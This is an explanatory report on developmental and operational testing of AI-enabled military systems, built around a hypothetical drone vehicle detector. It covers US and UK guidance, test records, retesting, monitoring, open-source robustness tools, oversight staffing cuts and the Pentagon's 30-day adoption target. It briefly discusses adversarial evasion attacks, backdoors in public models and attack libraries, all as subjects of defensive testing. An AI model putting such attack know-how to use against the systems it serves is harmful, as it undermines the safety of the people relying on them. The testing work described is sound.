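The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook is largely a response to this difficulty of generalising from particular tests. The department recommends formal methods as a supplement to physical tests, and it wants testers to join a project before anyone has trained a model. They can then ask whether there is enough suitable data, whether the drone can power and cool the computer that the network needs, and whether people can do the tasks left to them.

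Testers who review the draft contract can also catch a badly chosen performance target before it affects training. In one of the guidebook's examples, a contractor earns incentives for detecting chemical attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector raises many more false alarms, possibly enough to make it useless on real missions. Testers who arrive after training can only report the problem.

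Program managers connect tests to decisions with an Integrated Decision Support Key, a table that lists upcoming decisions and the test data each one requires. The drone's table might show that the decision to buy 500 drones requires recall by terrain and results from operators. If no planned test supplies the operators' results, managers can see the gap years before the decision.

The guidebook is advice, not binding policy. As of May 2026, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing had not approved a formal policy for AI and was referring testers to the guidebook in the meantime, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no revision or withdrawal of the guidebook as of June 2026. A second version is expected, since Jordan and Sparrow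 (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, invited people to take part in it. The US Department of Defense published a companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, in September 2025.

### The British rules

The British equivalent has more force but gives less detail on methods. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) separates what teams must do from what they should do. They must demonstrate that a system works throughout its operational design domain, including at the boundaries and in realistic edge cases, and that it behaves safely outside that domain. For the drone, that means showing what happens in fog, which its specification excludes. Teams should also provide evidence that they have tested enough, such as the share of the design domain that their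 tests cover.

Where AI replaces people, JSP 936 lets a team argue that the risk is no greater than before, a comparison the drone's specification lacks. If soldiers with binoculars find 70% of vehicles in the wartime mix of open fields and woods, a detector that finds 83% might be worth fielding despite failing its specification. But the ministry forbids the use of AI where the uncertainty about the evidence is too great.

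British and American documents use different terms for similar datasets. In JSP 936, developers use "test data" to decide when they have trained a model enough, which is roughly how the Americans use a "validation dataset". A separate team then checks the finished model on "verification data", the counterpart of the Pentagon's independent test dataset.

The ministry concedes that JSP 936 is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools and frameworks are still in development. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, still treats JSP 936 as the current directive. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, two years after the current version.

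### Records that let someone repeat a test

If an analyst wants to repeat the haze test in 2028, the score of 78% is not enough. The analyst needs:

- the model file that ran, after any compression, with its digital fingerprint;
- the exact version of the images and labels, and a note of which flight each image came from;
- the version of every tool and library, with stored copies in case the developers abandon them;
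- the settings, including haze strength, confidence threshold, required overlap and random seed;
- the raw predictions, so that a later analyst can apply a different metric.

One missing setting can change the verdict. For example, lowering the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.3 turns some misses into hits.

A data card is a short document that gives a dataset's source, purpose, date, processing steps and known limits. A model card is a similar document for a model, giving its intended use and known weaknesses. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the UK's Defence AI Centre also provides templates for system cards, because a model card doesn't show the risks of the system around the model. Cards go out of date, so the Pentagon's checklist in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes updating them after testing.

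An inventory of AI components lists a model's parts and their versions, as a software bill of materials does for a program. If researchers find a backdoor in a public model, an agency with inventories can look up every system built from it. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That would cover a coding assistant that helped write the drone's software, but it is unclear whether it would cover the detector itself.

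NIST has drafted common templates for such records. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and one for models. Their use is voluntary, and organisations can extend them with profiles for their own needs. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit the final text as a proposal for an international standard.

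The templates fit the drone only partly. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, and leave out whole systems because practices for documenting them are less mature. That definition would exclude the confidence threshold, the camera and the operator's screen, though each affects what the platoon sees. The drafts also concern public documents. Test results that help a buyer can also help an attacker, as the draft acknowledges, so a defence agency would keep a fuller version to itself.

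### What to retest after an update

JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour whenever a team updates a model. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Repeat | Results that can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Every test that ran or scanned the model | Checks of the unchanged test images, tests of the radio |
| New confidence threshold | Recall, false alarms, trials with operators | Scans of the weights |
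| New camera or camera software | Performance on new images, haze sweep, real flights | Scans of the weights |
| New region, same drone | Test for distribution shift, score on labelled local images, trial with a platoon | Tests of the onboard computer's speed |

A retrained detector can score higher overall and still miss vehicles that the old version found. Suppose the old version found 2,790 of 3,000 vehicles and the new one finds 2,820. The new version may have gained 120 vehicles and lost 90. If the 90 are scattered at random, the update is probably an improvement. If 60 of them are trucks in the desert, the new version has become worse at finding such trucks, and a unit in the desert should keep the old one. The agency therefore has to compare the versions vehicle by vehicle, which is possible only if it kept the raw predictions. It should also add vehicles missed in service to a permanent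 test set that every new version has to pass.

This work continues for as long as the drone is in service. The Department of Defense warns that test teams and facilities will need to stay open and funded after fielding, when a conventional program might close them.

### What monitoring adds

Once the drone is in service, the agency can sample the conditions that matter, which no test range could supply. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor the system's performance, and also its environment, to see whether the system is still inside its design domain. Software can track the environment automatically, from the brightness and sharpness of the images or the number of detection boxes per flight. Performance is harder to monitor because someone has to mark every vehicle in stored video.

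The Department of Defense wants testers and users to set thresholds that trigger an intervention. Suppose analysts mark 200 vehicles a week, from many flights, and raise an alarm if the detector missed 25 or more. If recall stays at 93%, they will raise a false alarm about once every five years. If recall drops to 85%, they have about an 86% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. A drop to 89%, just below the requirement, takes between three and four weeks to detect on average. Marking more vehicles would shorten the delay but would take more of the analysts' time.

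The drone can also react by itself through runtime assurance, in which a decision module checks each of the learned model's inputs and outputs and switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative when a check fails. The alternative could be plain video with a warning that detection is off. Testers then have to check the module too, including whether it detects unfamiliar images and switches in time, as well as whether the operator can cope without detection boxes.

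Monitoring helps only if someone is required to act on the results. CSIS notes that the British duty to monitor does not yet translate into concrete contract terms, so a contractor may have no obligation to the ministry when recall falls. Monitoring also comes too late to protect the first platoon that relies on a bad detector. The Department of Defense suggests fielding in phases to reduce that risk. The agency could give 20 drones to one battalion, label the vehicles in their video for two months, and release the other 480 only if recall at the edges of woods remains acceptable.

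## Can defence organisations depend on open tools and existing test offices?

The test agency has to repeat its tests after every update for as long as the drone is in service, perhaps ten or fifteen years. It needs tools that will keep running for that long and testers who are free to report bad results. Many of the tools come from researchers who have no obligation to the agency. In the United States, the office that oversees operational tests has lost much of its staff.

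### How long open tools stay maintained

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examines the histories of 28 tools. The researchers took 11 from an earlier comparison and found the other 17 by searching GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They searched only for Python projects, using 43 search terms and keeping up to ten results per query, which produced 334 candidates. They rejected 317, including course assignments, duplicates and code that merely reproduces one paper.

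A tool counted as active if the main version of its code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active, including IBM's ART library, and 22 were not. The owner of the remaining tool had archived it, which makes the code read-only.

Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was still maintained. CleverHans has more stars (a kind of public bookmark) than any other tool in the study, but its code last changed in 2023. The European Defence Agency's working group still listed it among its example toolkits in 2025.

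The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long tools stay active, because five tools hadn't stopped yet and their full lifespans were unknown. The method counts each tool only for as long as it has been observed. In a hypothetical set of five tools, one stops after a year, which leaves 4/5, or 80%, still active. Another is two years old and still active when the study ends, so it leaves the count without being recorded as stopped. If one of the other three stops in its third year, the estimate falls to 0.80 × 2/3, or 53%.

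By this method, half of the tools become inactive within 40.6 months of the first change to their code, and about 30% are still active after five years. The paper also reports a conflicting set of results with a median of 34.7 months. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because the lower one treats a tool as inactive from its last change and the higher one from 180 days later.

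These odds get worse when a toolchain depends on several tools. If the agency builds one from four new tools, each with an independent 30% chance of still being active after five years, the chance that all four are still active is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The agency should therefore plan from the start to replace some tools and maintain others itself.

An inactive tool can still be usable, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress. AutoAttack's code also last changed in 2023, though a benchmark that never changes makes results from different years easier to compare. But it may stop running as the software around it changes, and its results may overstate robustness once newer attacks appear. The 180-day rule can also count a neglected tool as active, since correcting one spelling mistake is enough.

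The sample leaves out much of what a defence tester would use, including Armory, Dioptra, the JATIC tools that test images and datasets, and the formal verifiers from the annual competition. Only three of its 28 tools are for large language models, and garak, PyRIT, Inspect and promptfoo are not among them. Government programs and companies pay for most of the omitted tools, so these may last longer than a research group's side project. But several may lose support at once when a budget ends, as JATIC's is due to in fiscal year 2029.

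Evasion attacks make up 89.1% of the attacks that the 28 tools support. An agency can therefore choose from dozens of ways to alter an image, but far fewer ready-made ways to test for poisoned data, backdoors or theft of the model. The percentage is based on the number of methods, not their quality, and popular methods such as PGD appear in many libraries.

### Getting a tool into a defence company

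Suppose the drone's contractor wants to run ART on a classified network. The library is free, but installing it normally fetches dozens of other packages from the internet, and some tools also download pre-trained networks the first time they run. These downloads fail on a network without internet access, so the contractor has to collect all the files on a connected computer, scan them, transfer them by an approved route and store them on an internal server. The contractor can find most of the missing files by rehearsing the installation and first run on an ordinary laptop with its network connection switched off.

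Someone then has to approve the software. Reviewers want to know where each package came from and whether it has known flaws, and antivirus programs may flag a library designed to carry out attacks. One military service does not always accept another's approval. The Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would standardise the process across the services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

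Licences are usually a smaller obstacle. All 28 tools in the study have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, and such licences can't exclude military users. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, which matters if a contractor builds the tool into a product. Pre-trained networks and datasets have their own licences, which may well forbid commercial or military use.

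Export rules generally do not cover published code, at least in the United States. They can apply to what the contractor adds, such as a plug-in that imitates the drone's thermal camera or a list of patterns that defeat its detector. Showing either one to a foreign colleague might require a licence. An engineer can even break the rules by attaching the image that made the software crash to a public bug report.

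The contractor should also freeze the version of each tool for as long as it wants to compare results, since a new release may change an attack's default settings. But a frozen tool keeps its security flaws and may not support newer types of network. When the contractor upgrades a tool, it can run the old and new versions on the same reference model. If robust accuracy falls from 28% to 25%, the upgrade accounts for the 3-point drop.

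Relying on open tools takes paid work. Even ART, which has 109 contributors and backing from a Linux Foundation organisation, took an average of 173 days to close a reported issue. A contractor with a delivery date can't wait that long, so it needs an engineer who can repair the library, or a support contract with people who can. It should send general repairs back to the project, because a private copy gets harder to update with every change. Owotogbe and colleagues also advise organisations to monitor changes to the tools they depend on and plan how to replace each one.

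### Building, buying or sharing

The alternatives to an open tool have problems of their own:

| | Build it alone | Buy a product | Share an open tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the mission | Best | Depends on the vendor | Needs private additions |
| Who can check the method | Only the company, unless it shows others the code | The vendor, and the buyer if the contract allows | Anyone |
| Who repairs it | The company's own staff | The vendor, while it stays in business | Whoever volunteers or gets paid |
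| Main danger | The two people who understand it leave | The buyer can't switch | Everyone waits for somebody else to maintain it |

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack library takes 8 person-years to build and 2 a year to maintain, or 28 over ten years. Each company also spends half a person-year annually on approval and installation, or 5 over the same period. A company working alone would spend 33 person-years. If seven companies shared the library, each would spend 4 on the library and 5 on approval and installation. Approval and installation would then take each company more work than its share of the library, so the companies would save more by accepting one another's approvals than by finding an eighth partner.

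Sharing can also spread mistakes, since a wrong formula like the one in DataEval's documentation can mislead every user, and an enemy can study a public attack library as easily as a tester can. The agency can share the parts that contain no secrets, such as interfaces, standard attacks and metrics, and build its own threat models and test data. It could also share test ranges. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a national directory of test facilities, including private ones, that the Pentagon and its contractors could use.

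### Suppliers that test their own models

A contractor should test its own model, because it has full access and can repair faults cheaply. But it also earns money when the model passes, and it doesn't have to cheat for this to distort the results. Suppose the detector's true recall is 89%, just below the required 90%. In a test with 1,000 independent vehicles, luck alone gives it a score of 90% or more about 17% of the time. If the contractor runs ten such tests on different images and reports the best, the chance of a pass rises to

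1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

The engineers might sincerely believe that the nine other tests used unsuitable images. The agency can prevent selective reporting by fixing the test plan in advance, asking for every result and repeating some of the tests on its independent test dataset.

Government program managers have a similar conflict of interest, since a failed test can delay or end their program. For this reason, Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 and had it report directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that neither program managers nor the people who built a system can be relied on to say whether its tests were sound.

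### The reduced operational test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shed staff and end its contractor support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results a year later. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists these authorised civilian positions:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
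|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval, space and land warfare | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Critics usually quote a steeper fall. In August, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that cites GAO's briefing slides for a drop from 126 positions to 30. The letter doesn't explain the higher starting figure, which may include vacant posts. It also omits that a quarter of the positions lost in GAO's table had returned by January. The recovery was uneven, and land warfare, which would probably cover a platoon's drone, went from 19 positions to 4 and then to 5.

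The office also oversees fewer programs. Its list shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO gives several reasons for the drop, so the staff cuts don't explain all of it. Dividing the list by the number of positions in the four warfare areas gives 4.3 programs per position before the cuts and 6.2 in January 2026, a 45% increase that doesn't account for the 100 to 200 contractors who left.

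The department called the functions it removed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory" and expected to save about $300 million a year. The claim of redundancy has some merit, because each service has its own test organisation. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make some sense. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

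But at least one of the functions was not redundant. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, managed the office's test data under contract. When that work stopped, staff had trouble for about two months getting the data, which wouldn't have happened if someone else had been doing the same job. The office had the same weakness as a company that relies on one outside maintainer for its tools. Where the office does repeat a service's work, some repetition is the purpose of an independent check.

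GAO's most alarming finding, that weapons may reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, comes from the office's action officers, who assess individual programs. They said they had more programs than before, or programs in fields they didn't know. They are well placed to judge, but they had just lost most of their colleagues, which may have influenced their view. GAO examined documents and staffing data and interviewed officials, so its review shows that the office lost capacity but not how many faults it has missed.

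AI systems may receive less oversight than tanks or ships, because many new systems go through the "middle tier", a faster route that skips some of the usual acquisition steps. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them.

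Outsiders can now see less of the office's work because, by the end of July 2026, it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) relays the department's explanation that enemies could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That is a real concern for future reports, but a weaker reason to remove old ones, which anyone interested has had years to copy.

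### The 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. It directs CDAO to agree on a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables" deployment within 30 days of a model's public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. This is a little narrower than the description in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, where Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that the Pentagon must adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. The strategy does not require any unit to switch on day 30. The target would cover the language model that writes reports from the drone's detections, but not the detector, which has no public release.

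The memo does put testers under pressure in other ways. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and it sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Much of the procedure for testing AI rests on manuals and guidebooks, so the board could waive it. The memo also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without giving evidence for that ranking. But one of its orders should help testers. Program managers must obtain interfaces and documentation good enough for a third party to connect its own components without the main contractor's help, and a test harness needs much the same interfaces and documentation.

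### Is slow adoption a danger too?

Plumb, a former head of CDAO, and Horowitz, another former defence official, argue for faster AI adoption in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They say that the United States and China are competing over adoption more than invention, and that the Pentagon keeps running successful trials that never spread. They don't propose skipping tests, and they reject the idea that fast adoption and responsible use are opposites. Their best example is a program that combines data for military command centres. Users worked directly with the engineers, and the program had a basic working version after 18 months and went into use worldwide six months later. Although it took two years rather than 30 days, it is good evidence that a large program can move quickly.

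Delay certainly has a cost. In the earlier comparison, soldiers with binoculars found 70% of vehicles and the detector 83%, so every month of further tests costs the platoon 13 points. If the detector has a hidden fault and finds only 60%, fielding it early costs 10 points instead. With p as the chance of such a fault, fielding now is better on average if

13 × (1 − p) > 10 × p,

which holds for any p below 57%. That leaves a lot of room for speed. But the sum counts only missed vehicles. If the detector marks a bus as an armoured vehicle and the crew believes it, somebody may fire on the bus, and a few such cases could outweigh months of better detection. Plumb and Horowitz don't estimate either cost.

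Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but they criticise the Pentagon for not building up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They point out that on 1 May the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They also report that it missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. They expect haste to backfire, because operators learn to avoid a model when nobody has worked out how it fails.

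The evidence mostly supports them on capacity. The Mystic Depot request shows the government was still looking for a common evaluation harness two months after the strategy appeared. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the framework isn't due until June 2027, 17 months after the memo set its 30-day target.

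Thirty days can be enough to test a new model if the tests already exist. Automated red-teaming takes only an afternoon, and ten operators working about 20 hours each could check 1,200 draft reports. But writing realistic tasks, collecting secret test data and agreeing on what counts as a failure can take months, and a field exercise won't fit into the schedule.

The testing time a model needs also depends on its job. A mistake in a routine memo does little harm, but Kane and Chaudhry describe how US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's model, within a larger targeting system to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of its campaign against Iran. The strategy sets the same 30-day goal for both uses. An office could meet that goal by releasing each new model for drafting first and keeping the old one for targeting until the longer tests are complete.

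### Changes since August 2026

In October, GAO published a report on the Pentagon's efforts towards responsible AI. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* relays its findings that the Responsible AI Division, part of CDAO, had filled 3 of its 10 positions in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring. The division works on policy and doesn't test weapons, so this is only indirect evidence of limited test capacity, which the cuts to the operational test office also suggest. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the division's staffing needs.

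Congress could change how the department tests AI through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's text includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. It would also make the department set risk-based requirements for testing autonomous weapons and AI that influences the use of force, including rapid revalidation. For the drone, that would mean a quick, repeatable set of tests after each retraining. The version the House passed on 22 July also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

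None of this was law by early December. The Senate voted in July against opening debate on its own version, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total spending and military action against Iran as the main obstacles. If the two chambers don't agree on a text before the new Congress meets in January, the bills will expire. The Democrats, who will then control both chambers, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.
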